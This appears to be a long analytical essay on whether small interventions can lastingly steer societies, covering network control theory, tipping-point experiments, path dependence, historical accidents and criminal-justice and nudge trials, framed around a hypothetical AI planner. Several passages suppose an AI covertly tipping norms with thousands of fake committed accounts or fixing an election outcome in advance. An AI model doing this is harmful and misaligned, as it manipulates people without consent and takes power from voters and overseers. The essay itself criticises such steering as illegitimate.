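Mathematically, fading is a link from a node to itself. In a network where every node has one, the method can pick all N self-links, since no two share a starting node or an end node. M then equals N, so the minimum number of driver nodes is one. This is true of the chain, the hub and every network in the table.

A single signal sent through the hub can be enough to control each spoke separately. Suppose the hub passes on whatever it receives, and at each step the three spokes keep 90%, 50% and 10% of their previous values before adding the new signal. A planner who wants to raise only the first spoke by 1 can send signals of 3.125, −1.875 and 0.156 in turn. The first spoke ends at 3.125 × 0.81 − 1.875 × 0.9 + 0.156 = 1, while the other two end at zero. The spokes' values decay at different rates, so the timing of a signal changes how much of it remains in each spoke.

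One driver node is not enough if the spokes' states all fade at the same rate, because they then move together as before. In a later review, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2015) explain that adding identical self-links to every node doesn't change the number of driver nodes. So the original figures apply to people whose opinions never fade or all fade at the same rate, while one driver node is enough for people whose opinions fade at different rates.

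Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one signal could control a real network "neither reasonable nor practical" and use it to argue that counting driver nodes is the wrong way to judge how controllable a network is. Gates and Rocha (2016) make a similar point in the title of their paper, *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*.

The single signal may also have to go to many nodes, so "one variable" in this mathematics can mean a broadcast to a whole population. Nepusz and Vicsek, in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011), distinguish driver nodes from "driven" nodes, which are all the nodes that receive a signal. When every node has a self-link, the matching method produces one signal wired to every node. But Cowan and colleagues show that the signal only needs to enter at enough nodes for every other node to lie downstream, which in the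 chain and the hub means node 1 alone.

Controllability also means only that signals can bring the network to a state, which it may leave immediately. In the hub example, the first spoke drops to 0.9 one step after reaching 1. A steady signal of size s would eventually hold the spokes at 10s, 2s and 1.1s, so no steady signal can keep the first at 1 and the others at zero. Cowan and colleagues note that holding several values at chosen levels takes at least as many independent signals as values.

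### Enormous pushes and long detours

If the spokes instead keep 90%, 89% and 88% of their values, the network still passes Kalman's test with one signal. But raising only the first spoke by 1 takes successive signals of 5,000, −8,850 and 3,916. Their effects almost cancel, so an error of 0.1% in the first signal moves all three spokes by about 4, four times the intended change. Cowan and colleagues call such systems "almost uncontrollable" and say engineers treat them as uncontrollable in practice.

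Researchers measure the effort as "control energy", the sum of the squared signals over time. In a social network this isn't physical energy, but it indicates how strongly someone has to intervene. Raising the first spoke alone takes an energy of about 13 when the spokes' values decay at very different rates, and about 119 million when the rates are nearly equal. Raising all three spokes together by 1 takes an energy of 1 in either case.

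According to Liu and Barabási, the energy needed for the most difficult change in a network of N nodes grows roughly as e^N with one driver node and as e^(N/N_D) with N_D driver nodes. For 100 nodes, ignoring constants, that is about 10⁴³ with one driver node, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty.

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tested whether a computer could calculate the signals needed to control a network. They generated random linear networks that a single signal could control in theory, then calculated the lowest-energy signals for moving each network to a chosen state. The calculated signals nearly always missed that state when they drove fewer than about 20% of the nodes, and nearly always reached it when they drove slightly more.

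The cause was rounding, since the computer worked with about 16 digits. The calculation gets exponentially harder as the number of driven nodes falls, so each extra digit lets the planner do without only a few more nodes. Sun and Motter compare this to long-range forecasting in a chaotic system, where extra precision also helps very little.

They also found that even when the calculation works, the path to a nearby target can be very long. When they drove 15% of the nodes in networks of 100, the average path to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 units long. Similar detours happen in a car, because the driver controls its speed directly but its position only through the speed. If the car is moving forward, the driver has to brake, stop and reverse to reach a point even one metre behind it. In a network, every node that the planner can't push directly may need a similar detour, and the detours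 for different nodes interfere with each other.

In a society, a detour like that would lead through conditions very unlike both the present and the goal. It would also make the calculation unreliable, because a linear model usually describes a real system well only near its current state. Sun and Motter worked with noise-free networks and knew every link exactly, so a real-world planner would have a harder task.

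A "small change" can mean adjusting few variables or adjusting each one only slightly, and there is a trade-off between the two. A planner who adjusts few variables may have to make very large and extraordinarily precise adjustments, and has to adjust many variables to keep each adjustment slight.

This applies most strongly to someone who wants to set every node separately, which is much more than an AI would need to fix one outcome. A party that wants to win an election doesn't care which people vote for it, and moving everyone in the same direction can take little effort, as with the three spokes. Duan, Nishikawa and Motter (2022) note in *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* that research has shifted towards measuring how difficult control is, and towards controlling only a chosen set of nodes. Most real systems are also nonlinear, so a planner may be able to push a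 system just far enough for it to settle into a new state by itself.

### Tipping a group of people

Groups of people sometimes have tipping points, unlike a linear network, where a slightly larger push has only a slightly larger effect. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, members met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They gained money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody was paid for getting the whole group to agree, but each group soon settled on one name.

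The researchers' confederates then began to insist on a different name, whatever their partners did. When confederates made up less than 25% of a group, the old name survived. At 25% or more, most or all of the group switched. In a group of 24, adding a sixth confederate would reach that threshold. Ten groups are a small sample, but the result matched the threshold the researchers' model predicted.

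A simplified model shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose everyone in a large group uses whichever of two names most of their last three partners used, except for a committed minority who always use the new name. If the minority is 10% of the group, the new name levels off at about 17% of all choices. If it is 12%, each convert makes further converts more likely until everyone uses the new name. The threshold is exactly one-ninth, or about 11%. It rises to about 16.5% if people remember five partners and about 24% if they remember eleven. The threshold depends on how people decide, so 25% is not a general law of society.

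The number of people needed to change a norm also depends on what they have to lose. In the naming experiment, people had no reason to prefer one name to another. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gave people gradually stronger reasons to abandon a norm, but anyone who broke it early lost money. Many groups kept the norm after it had become harmful to them. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would change in 96% of cases, though the researchers had set the payoffs and so knew what each person stood to gain.

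Groups of language models have tipping points too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 to 200 copies of a model played a similar naming game, each remembering only its own recent rounds. The copies settled on shared names without central instruction, and a committed minority could overturn those names. The required size of the minority depended on the model and the name already in use, so a planner could not assume a threshold of 25%, even in a population of near-identical agents.

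A big advantage of a threshold for someone who wants to tip a society is that the change can last without further effort. In the simplified model, the committed people can leave once everyone has switched, because the others now remember only the new name. Few of the networks discussed above have a similar advantage.

But reaching the threshold can take many people. In a country with 40 million adults, a quarter is 10 million people, all of whom must hold out while most of those around them disagree. An effort that recruits only half of them may have almost no visible effect. Stubborn opponents can also raise the threshold. In the simplified model with a memory of three, it rises from 11% to about 13.5% if 10% of the group never give up the old name.

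A small change is enough only when a society is close to its threshold. The planner has to know where the threshold is and how many people are already committed, and nobody can observe either number directly outside the laboratory. A planner could also start in a small community, where a quarter of the people is only a handful, and hope that the change spreads. Whether it will is uncertain because, as Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Social Physics*, people may adopt a new behaviour only after several of their contacts have done so, whereas a single contact can pass on a disease.

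AI might make a committed minority much easier to assemble. Kertész and colleagues describe online platforms as becoming mixed networks of people and artificial agents, which both produce and pass on messages. One operator could run thousands of accounts that never change their position. The accounts would help only if people treated them as members of their group, and the naming experiments don't show whether people would do so on matters they care about.

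### Unknown networks and changing rules

To use any of these methods, a planner needs a map of the links, the rules by which nodes respond, and the numbers in those rules. Liu and Barabási say that obtaining all three at once is still infeasible for most complex systems. In 2015, maps of the interactions between proteins in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible total. A society is probably harder to map, because people move and their relationships change.

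A small mistake in a map can change the number of driver nodes a network appears to need. If node 4 in the chain receives its input from node 2 rather than node 3, the network needs two driver nodes instead of one (assuming no self-links). Social maps contain many such mistakes because researchers usually draw them from records such as phone calls and online follows. Kertész and colleagues warn that these records don't all capture the same kind of relationship. A map that adds up contacts over time can also show routes that never existed. If Ben speaks to Carla on Monday and Anna speaks to Ben on Tuesday, the map connects Anna to Carla through Ben, but Anna's news could not have reached Carla that way.

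It is also hard to tell whether linked people influence each other. Friends often hold similar opinions, but they may have persuaded each other, become friends because they already agreed, or read the same newspaper. A planner who mistakes similarity for influence will try to spread changes through links that don't transmit them. An AI could run experiments to identify which links carry influence, but meanwhile people form and drop ties, and institutions change the rules under which people interact. Both kinds of change make earlier measurements less useful, so a planner who keeps measuring has an advantage over one who acts only once.

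### Control and legitimacy

Having the map and the rules would not give a planner the right to use them. Kertész and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers who mostly apply physics to social questions, write that "legitimate social steering is not equivalent to controllability". They want future work on interventions to include rights, consent, transparency, democratic oversight and ways for people to contest what is done to them.

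Kalman's condition can be used to test whether a planner can reach any chosen state, but not to decide who should choose it. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds that there is no established science for determining which goal a planner should optimise for a society. Governments also choose goals without such a science, but voters can remove a government whose goals they dislike. An AI that secured its preferred outcome in advance would take that power away from them.

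Pournaras and colleagues also argue that top-down control, even with good intentions, would cut deliberation short by choosing the outcome in advance. When people deliberate, they sometimes find solutions that nobody had thought of at the start, as when diplomacy replaces a likely bad result with a better one.

Small, unnoticed changes make the idea of fixing the future attractive, but they are especially hard to justify on these terms. Centola's confederates succeeded partly because the other players didn't know the confederates had instructions. In a laboratory game, the stakes are a few dollars and researchers can explain this afterwards. Citizens can't consent to an intervention they never hear about, and if the planner tells them, some will change their behaviour in response.

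## Has history turned on small events?

Nobody can see from outside how close a society is to a tipping point, so the main evidence about small causes comes from the past. On 9 August 1945, an American bomber carrying an atomic bomb set out for the Japanese city of Kokura. Its crew could not see the city through the cloud, so they flew on to Nagasaki, where the bomb left more than 25,000 people dead or missing. The cloud changed who died, but Davis and Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that Nagasaki's population returned to its prewar growth trend within about twenty years.

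### Single outcomes and long-run outcomes

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order or accidents of earlier events. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term had become little more than a fashionable way to say that history matters, and defines it more precisely. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run pattern also depends on what happened before, which is not true of every outcome-dependent process.

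Suppose two parties contest an election every four years, and the party in power wins 80% of the time. A planner rigs the first election for party A. Party A's chance of winning is then 80% in the second election, 54% in the sixth and about 50% in the eleventh. Each result depends on the one before, but in the long run each party governs half the time, whoever won first.

Page cites a theorem that gives conditions under which this must happen. A process's starting point does not affect its long-run pattern if the process has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and there is some route from every state to every other. For a one-off change to last for ever, at least one of these conditions has to fail. For example, the winner of the first election might abolish elections. But a planner may not need the change to last for ever. If the party in power won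 99% of the time, party A would still have an 80% chance of governing a century after the rigged election.

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem starts from events instead of processes. She proposes that events range from necessary to contingent, and that an event is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. On this account, an event can have ordinary causes and still be highly contingent.

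How contingent an event seems also depends on how we describe it. Bakaiev, who builds on Ben-Menahem's work, gives the example of the First World War. Nationalism, imperial rivalry and the conflict in the Balkans could each have helped to start a European war sometime early in the century, but far fewer things could have started one on 28 July 1914. Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turning in Sarajevo and stopped near the man who then shot him. Without that mistake, war would probably not have started on that date, but it is much harder to say whether one would have started by 1920.

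In a path-dependent process, an early accident can shift the odds, and later events may then reinforce the shift. This difference from chaos matters to a planner, because in a chaotic system the next small disturbance can undo the effect of the last one.

### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of self-reinforcement is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats.

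After two draws, the urn holds one, two or three red balls out of four, each with probability 1/3. This pattern continues, so red's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. But in any single run the share settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills.

Suppose a planner wants red to end up with a majority. If the planner does nothing, the chance is 50%. Adding one red ball before the first draw raises it to 75%, and adding six raises it to 1 − (1/2)⁷, or 99.2%. The same six balls achieve much less later on:

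| Balls in the urn when the planner acts | Chance of a final red majority after adding six red balls | Red balls needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black | 99.2% | 6 |
| 50 red, 50 black | 72% | about 26 |
| 5,000 red, 5,000 black | 52% | about 235 |

The table makes acting late look easier than it usually would be, because an urn with 10,000 balls is rarely split as evenly as the table assumes. If it held 4,000 red and 6,000 black balls, the planner would need to add about 2,260 red ones.

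So a small, early change to a self-reinforcing process can nearly settle the outcome, but only in broad terms. With six extra red balls at the start, red's final share has a 90% chance of being between 65% and 99%, and the planner can't choose where in that range.

The effect of an early lead depends on the rule for adding balls. Page also describes a balancing urn, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Politics sometimes works like this, when one side's victories push the other side to organise. If a balancing urn starts with six extra red balls, red's expected lead is less than half a ball by the time the urn holds 100, and in the long run the two colours are equal.

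### Keyboards, cars and health insurance

In the 1980s the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David argued that accidents like the first few draws from the urn could decide which technologies people use. Arthur's best-known model, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), has two technologies and two kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order.

Suppose half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each buyer values their favourite at five points more than the other. Each sale of a technology makes it worth one more point to every later buyer, perhaps because repairs become easier to get. Once A leads by six sales, even people who would have preferred B buy A, so every later sale goes to A. A planner can secure this outcome on the first day by giving away six units of A. If the planner switches to B after another thousand sales, it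 will take about a thousand free units of B just to reopen the contest.

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, which David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The designers of early typewriters arranged the letters partly to stop the metal arms from jamming. Typists learned this layout, and offices bought machines that typists could use, so the layout survived long after the jamming problem was gone. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which a rival layout designed by August Dvorak let typists work so much faster that retraining paid for itself within ten days.

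Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy's comparison was badly designed, and Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert. A more careful government study in 1956 found no good case for retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY faced many rivals in the 1880s and 1890s, when manufacturers competed in public typing contests.

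This seriously weakens the claim that an accident left the world with a bad keyboard, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was bound to win. If several layouts were about equally good, an early accident could easily have led to a different one, though the choice wouldn't have mattered much.

Page thinks the usual explanation of QWERTY, that popularity made it more useful, covers only half the cause. QWERTY's popularity would not have hurt the other layouts if people had been happy to buy and learn several. But most people want only one typewriter, and learning a second layout takes time, so each sale of one layout made the others less attractive. Page argues that path dependence usually comes from limits like these on money, time, space or attention, which make one choice exclude another. A planner who wants a small change to last should therefore look for choices that people can't easily make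 twice.

American health insurance is another example, from politics, in Page's summary of the political scientist Jacob Hacker's work. During the Second World War, wage controls prevented firms from raising pay but allowed them to offer better benefits. Some employers began to provide health insurance, and unions and workers came to expect it. The health system then grew up around employers, which made it harder for individuals to buy insurance themselves. A rule meant to control wages thus had a large and lasting effect on health insurance. But wage controls alone might not have been enough, because the effect also depended on the earlier failure to create national health insurance under Roosevelt.

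Even when every option becomes more attractive as it spreads, one may be almost certain to win. Both electric and petrol cars benefited in this way, and electric cars outsold petrol cars at first. But people could carry petrol in a can, while the electricity supply was mostly limited to cities, and most Americans lived outside them. Page guesses that petrol would win nearly every time if we could rerun history a million times.

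### Eight versions of the same chart

Nobody can rerun the history of the car, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reran a small music market. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they invited about 14,000 people to a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

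The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to a version of the site that hid other visitors' choices, and used the downloads there to measure each song's appeal. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference in the final charts had to come from chance, in who arrived and what they chose first.

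The eight worlds produced different hits. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52 Metro, ranked 26th for appeal but finished first in one world and 40th in another. In a second round, the researchers made popularity more visible by listing the songs in order of downloads, and the results became more unequal and harder to predict. Appeal still mattered, as the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

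This is unusually good evidence of contingency because it compares several histories of the same market. It also shows a limit on forecasting, since even someone who knew the exact appeal of every song on the first day could not have predicted which one would top a given chart.

In a follow-up experiment, Salganik and Watts let a song chart develop and then secretly reversed it, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). Most songs then gained downloads if they appeared popular and lost them if they appeared unpopular. But the very best songs climbed back over time, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Even reversing the whole chart, a bigger change than adding a few early downloads, did not fully overcome the differences in the songs' appeal.

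Listeners had little at stake and could decide in minutes, so we can't infer from their behavior that countries choose constitutions the same way.

### Assassins who missed

In November 1939 Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall where Adolf Hitler was due to speak. Fog prevented Hitler from flying back to Berlin as planned, so he finished early to catch a train. The bomb exploded 13 minutes after he left.

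The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used cases like this to measure how much one leader's death changes a country. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they compared assassinations with attempts that failed. Once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely luck, so the countries where attempts failed show roughly what would have happened elsewhere if the leader had survived. Comparing countries before and after an assassination would be misleading, because people tend to attack leaders in troubled times.

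"Hit or Miss?", a paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers 251 serious attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which succeeded. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed, and the difference was still there ten years later. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect. There were also some effects on wars, but these were less clear and depended on how intense the fighting already was.

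The 13-point figure is rough because it is based on only 59 deaths. But it is strong evidence that small accidents can affect national institutions, because in some of these cases the difference between success and failure was a few centimetres or a few minutes. *Do Leaders Matter?*, an earlier study by Jones and Olken (2005), found that leaders' deaths in office from natural causes or accidents changed economic growth, again mainly in autocracies.

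An effect of 13 points is far from the 99% that a planner wants. It is also an average, and some countries that lost an autocrat got another one. Killing a leader may change a country's history without giving anyone much control over the result.

### Bombed cities that grew back

Wartime bombing was a far bigger shock than the death of one leader. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, where they destroyed about 2.2 million buildings, killed 300,000 people and left 40% of the population homeless. If city sizes depended mainly on historical accidents, the bombed cities should have become permanently smaller relative to cities that weren't bombed.

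Davis and Weinstein tested this with the populations of 303 Japanese cities. They asked whether cities that shrank because of the bombing grew faster afterwards. A coefficient of 0 would mean that a city made up none of its losses, and −1 that it made up all of them. Their main estimate for 1960 was −1.05. When they adjusted for differences in cities' growth before the war, it was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. So the typical city had regained its relative size within twenty years.

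Government rebuilding money doesn't explain this recovery. In the most heavily destroyed cities, it added less than one percentage point to population growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by 55% to 96%. A better explanation is that most of the missing people may have been refugees who went home, but that can't be the whole explanation for Hiroshima, where the bomb killed about a fifth of the population. Hiroshima took longer than other cities to recover, but it also returned to its earlier trend.

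Davis and Weinstein conclude that the lasting advantages of a place, such as a river, a plain or access to the sea, largely determine how big its city becomes. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), they found that bombed cities usually regained even the industries they had before the war.

Kohei Takeda and Atsushi Yamagishi offer a different explanation for Hiroshima's recovery in *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024). The bomb destroyed the city centre, but the centre recovered within five years. In their model, people and firms returned mainly because they wanted to be near other people and firms. The model also allows an outcome in which the centre never recovered. People's expectations may have decided which outcome occurred, since returning made sense only if others were going to return too.

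If that is right, the recovery of Hiroshima's centre is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because an outcome that survives an atomic bomb can still be vulnerable to a change in expectations. The bombing studies show how city populations respond to the loss of people and buildings, but a planner might have used some other method.

Predictability also depends on the level of detail. Davis and Weinstein suggest that Tokyo may have been destined to be a great city, but the character of each district was much harder to foresee.

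### Effects that last for centuries

Japan recovered quickly, but some economists have found lasting effects elsewhere. Melissa Dell studied a system of forced labour that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, more than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica.

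Dell compared Peruvian districts just inside and just outside the boundary of this system, along a stretch where the land and people on either side had been similar. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and stunted growth was about six percentage points more common among their children. She attributes the gap to large estates, which developed mainly outside the boundary and whose owners had the influence to get roads built. Districts inside still have fewer roads, and more of their farmers grow food only for themselves.

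The labour system was a large cause, as it took one man in seven for more than two hundred years. But for a single village the cause could be small, since a slightly different boundary might have left the villagers' descendants noticeably better off.

The economic historian Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this kind. Neighbouring places resemble each other in things like climate, crops and language, so a thousand districts provide far less information than a thousand separate cases. Suppose the districts amount to 20 independent regions. The usual formula then makes the margin of error about seven times too small, since √(1,000/20) ≈ 7. A result that appears to be ten standard errors from zero is only about 1.4 standard errors away, which could easily be chance.

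In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced each study's historical cause with random patterns that varied smoothly across the map, as real geography does. For most of the studies, these patterns often explained the modern data better than the historical cause did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for broad geographical trends. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

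Hans-Joachim Voth, who has written several persistence studies, defended the field in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2021). One answer to Kelly is that the better studies compare close neighbours, or use archives to trace how an effect passed from one generation to the next, instead of relying on a correlation across a whole map. Another is that controls for geographical trends can remove real effects, because historical events also create broad regional patterns.

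Both answers are partly convincing, and the first helps defend Dell's study. She compares districts near a boundary, so trends across the whole country are less likely to distort her results than those of most studies Kelly criticised. But her study still depends on one boundary, and neighbouring districts along it are not independent of one another. Kelly's tests make it hard to trust a persistence study whose only evidence is a striking map and a very small margin of error.

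Even if every published result were correct, the literature would give a biased picture of how long effects usually last. Researchers look for ancient causes that still matter, and few would write a paper about the thousands of old boundaries that have left no trace.

### Recognising a turning point in time

Chance seems to matter most when the alternatives are closely matched, as with songs of middling quality or workable keyboard layouts. It matters least when many separate causes push in the same direction, as they may have done for Japan's large cities. The death of an autocrat falls in between, since it changes the odds without settling the result.

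The possible outcomes of a close contest can have very different consequences. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes. Palm Beach County had used a confusing ballot that listed candidates on two facing pages. In *The Butterfly Did It* (2001), Jonathan Wand and colleagues estimated that this ballot led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to vote by mistake for a minor candidate, Pat Buchanan. With a clearer ballot, Al Gore would almost certainly have become president.

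This ballot is one of the best examples in history of a small change with an enormous effect. But the official who approved it was trying to make the print large enough for elderly voters. To use it deliberately, a planner would have had to know that the election would depend on Florida and that the margin there would be smaller than the number of voters the ballot confused. In most other years or states, the same ballot would not have changed anything important.

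The philosopher Arthur Danto noticed that historians describe events in ways that people at the time could not. First Things' *Nonfixity of past* repeats his example, "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Nobody could have written that sentence in 1618, even with a complete record of everything up to then. A historian starts from an important result and works back to its causes, but a planner has to guess which of a huge number of small events will lead to something important.

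In the urn example, waiting for more evidence can make a small change less effective. Suppose the first three draws are red, red and black. That sequence has a probability of 1/12 in the self-reinforcing urn and 1/8 in the balancing one, so it does little to help a planner tell them apart. Yet six extra balls would have their greatest effect at this point if the urn is self-reinforcing, and would be wasted if it is balancing. By the time the urn is lopsided enough to make the rule obvious, six balls are no longer enough.

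An AI that had studied thousands of product launches might avoid some of this delay by recognising a self-reinforcing market on the first day. It would still have to judge which of those markets would matter. When Remington agreed to manufacture the typewriter in 1873, the keyboard layout would have been easy to change, but nobody had any reason to think it would outlast the machine.

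## Do small deliberate interventions have lasting effects?

Randomised trials are a better guide than history to what a planner could achieve, because researchers choose an intervention before seeing its effects, while historians pick out small events after seeing what came of them. In a trial, researchers give the intervention to people picked at random and later compare them with everyone else in the study. Most trials have had discouraging results.

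### Stevenson's argument

In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, Stevenson (2023) argues from fifty years of trials of criminal justice interventions that limited interventions seldom have large or lasting effects. She compares a person's life to an orange in a bowl. Someone can push the orange up the side, but it rolls back when they let go. She calls the forces that pull a life back in this way stabilisers. For example, a training scheme may give a former prisoner a job for a few months, but whatever made work hard to find before is still there when the scheme ends.

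In a cascade, the opposite of a stabiliser, one change leads to others. For example, a job pays for a flat, the flat makes it easier to stay off drugs, and the person's life takes a different course. A small change can fix the future only if it starts a cascade, and Stevenson thinks cascades are rare.

Her broadest evidence is a 2006 review of 122 trials, each with at least 100 participants. The trials tested counselling, boot camps, job training, intensive probation and many other programmes. Only 29 of the programmes (24%) significantly reduced offending. In 77 trials, offending was lower in the programme group, whether or not the difference was significant. If none of the programmes had any effect, chance alone would produce about 61 such results.

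These figures alone don't show that hardly any programmes work. If none had any effect, chance would have produced only about three significant improvements. If a trial had an 80% chance of detecting a programme that worked, about 27% of the programmes would have to work to produce 29 successes. If the trials were small and had only a 40% chance, about 57% would have to work. Both estimates are too high if researchers left failed trials unpublished, which Stevenson thinks is likely.

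Her evidence from repeated trials is stronger. In a Minneapolis trial, chance determined whether police responding to domestic violence arrested the suspect or gave advice and separated the couple. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months, and campaigners used the result to support mandatory arrest laws across the country. The government then funded six more trials, but only one found a significant benefit from arrest.

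Project HOPE in Hawaii punished every breach of probation immediately but mildly, for instance with a day in jail. A trial found large drops in drug use and time behind bars, and at least 160 places adopted the idea. Trials at five new sites detected no improvement over ordinary probation. When the original judge took part in another trial in Hawaii, participants failed fewer drug tests, but their total arrests and days in jail were the same as the comparison group's.

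City summer jobs for teenagers are one of the few programmes that have worked repeatedly. In Chicago, they cut violent crime among participants by 43% over 16 months. But the jobs don't seem to raise average wages or improve schooling afterwards, so there is little sign that even this success led to further changes.

### The iron law

The sociologist Peter Rossi had come to a similar view decades earlier. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, proposed an "iron law" that before anyone evaluates a large social programme, the best guess of its measured effect is zero. His "stainless steel law" adds that better evaluations come out closer to zero. In weak evaluations, a programme gets credit for people who signed up because they were already determined to change.

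Rossi admitted many exceptions, including the Minneapolis arrest experiment, which he listed before the later trials cast doubt on it. He also suggested, in what he called the zinc law, that people only evaluate programmes that are likely to fail. State pensions, for example, obviously raise the incomes of retired people, so nobody needed a trial to find that out.

Rossi (2003) partly retracted his laws of evaluation in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*. He said that he had based them on his impressions from reading evaluations, not on a systematic count. By then he knew of many sound studies that had found worthwhile effects, although he still believed that most found little or nothing.

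Rossi and Stevenson explain the failures differently. Rossi blamed ignorance and poor execution. Legislators designed programmes without understanding the problem or without knowing what would solve it, and organisations then delivered them badly. If that is the main reason, an AI planner that knew much more could do much better. If Stevenson is right about stabilisers, knowing more would help only if the AI learned where those stabilisers are weak.

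### The replies to Stevenson

Conversable Economist's *pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) recounts how the magazine Vital City invited a dozen or so social scientists to respond to Stevenson. Sherry Glied offers a third explanation in Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*. Most new ideas fail in every field, including medicine, where fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics study before clinical trials reach the market. Crime is also a very old problem, and people have already adopted many of the ideas that work. Even the ancient Romans knew that street lighting might reduce crime. On this view, an AI would find mostly small improvements, except where it could use something that earlier reformers didn't have.

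Small improvements are hard to detect, because a trial needs about four times as many people to find an effect half as large. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin studied an unusually large sample in *Health Insurance and Mortality* (2021). The American tax authority had written to 3.9 million households, chosen at random from 4.5 million that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance. The letters led more people to get insured. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death over the next two years for every 1,648 people sent a letter.

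The letters were about as small as an intervention can be, and they saved a few lives. But nobody can say whose, even now. A planner who wanted to save one particular person this way would almost certainly have failed.

Other replies defend modest gains. Aaron Chalfin, in Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, asks why a 5% or 10% improvement shouldn't count. He thinks Stevenson plays down good results from sending police to high-crime places, improving street lighting and planting vacant lots. Pyle (2023), in *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, also considers lighting and repairing derelict houses promising, cheap and apparently long-lasting.

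Street lights keep working after a study ends, unlike a course of counselling. Another reply, Vital City's *It's Hard to Change People*, argues that it is generally easier to change people's surroundings than to change the people themselves. Rossi's earlier brass law likewise holds that programmes meant to change individuals are especially likely to fail. A planner who wants a lasting effect may therefore do better to install something than to persuade someone. The effect lasts because the thing installed stays in place, and it may end if someone removes it.

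*Incrementalism Beats YOLO*, by Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig in Vital City, describes how repeated testing can improve a programme. Becoming a Man, a Chicago scheme that taught teenage boys to think before reacting, cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50% in two trials. The benefit faded soon after the sessions ended, and Stevenson reports that it was close to zero for later groups. Cook and Ludwig, the second of whom worked on that follow-up research, point out that the later estimates are very uncertain. The city then tried a version with mentors, called Choose 2 Change. Arrests for violent crime were 39% lower after 24 months, and there was still some effect after 36.

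That is a very good result for a city, but it gives a planner little control over any one teenager. If 10% of these teenagers would otherwise have been arrested for a violent crime, the programme would lower that to 6.1%, changing the outcome for about four in every hundred.

Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* objects that Stevenson relies too heavily on the 2006 review and ignores dozens of newer trials with good results. The complaint about the age of her evidence is fair, but we can't tell from a list of successes how many trials failed. Pyle asks, more usefully, how many interventions would have to work for the optimists to be right. A few good programmes would be enough for policymakers, but a planner who wants to fix a wide range of outcomes needs effective interventions for nearly all of them.

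### Nudges inside and outside the journals

A nudge is a slight change in how someone presents a choice, such as a reworded letter or a different default option. Several governments have set up "nudge units" to design and test them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American units, and compared them with nudge trials in academic journals.

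| | Average increase in people taking the desired action | Increase relative to people who were not nudged |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

According to DellaVigna and Linos, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For instance, the units often sent letters where academics had spoken to people in person.

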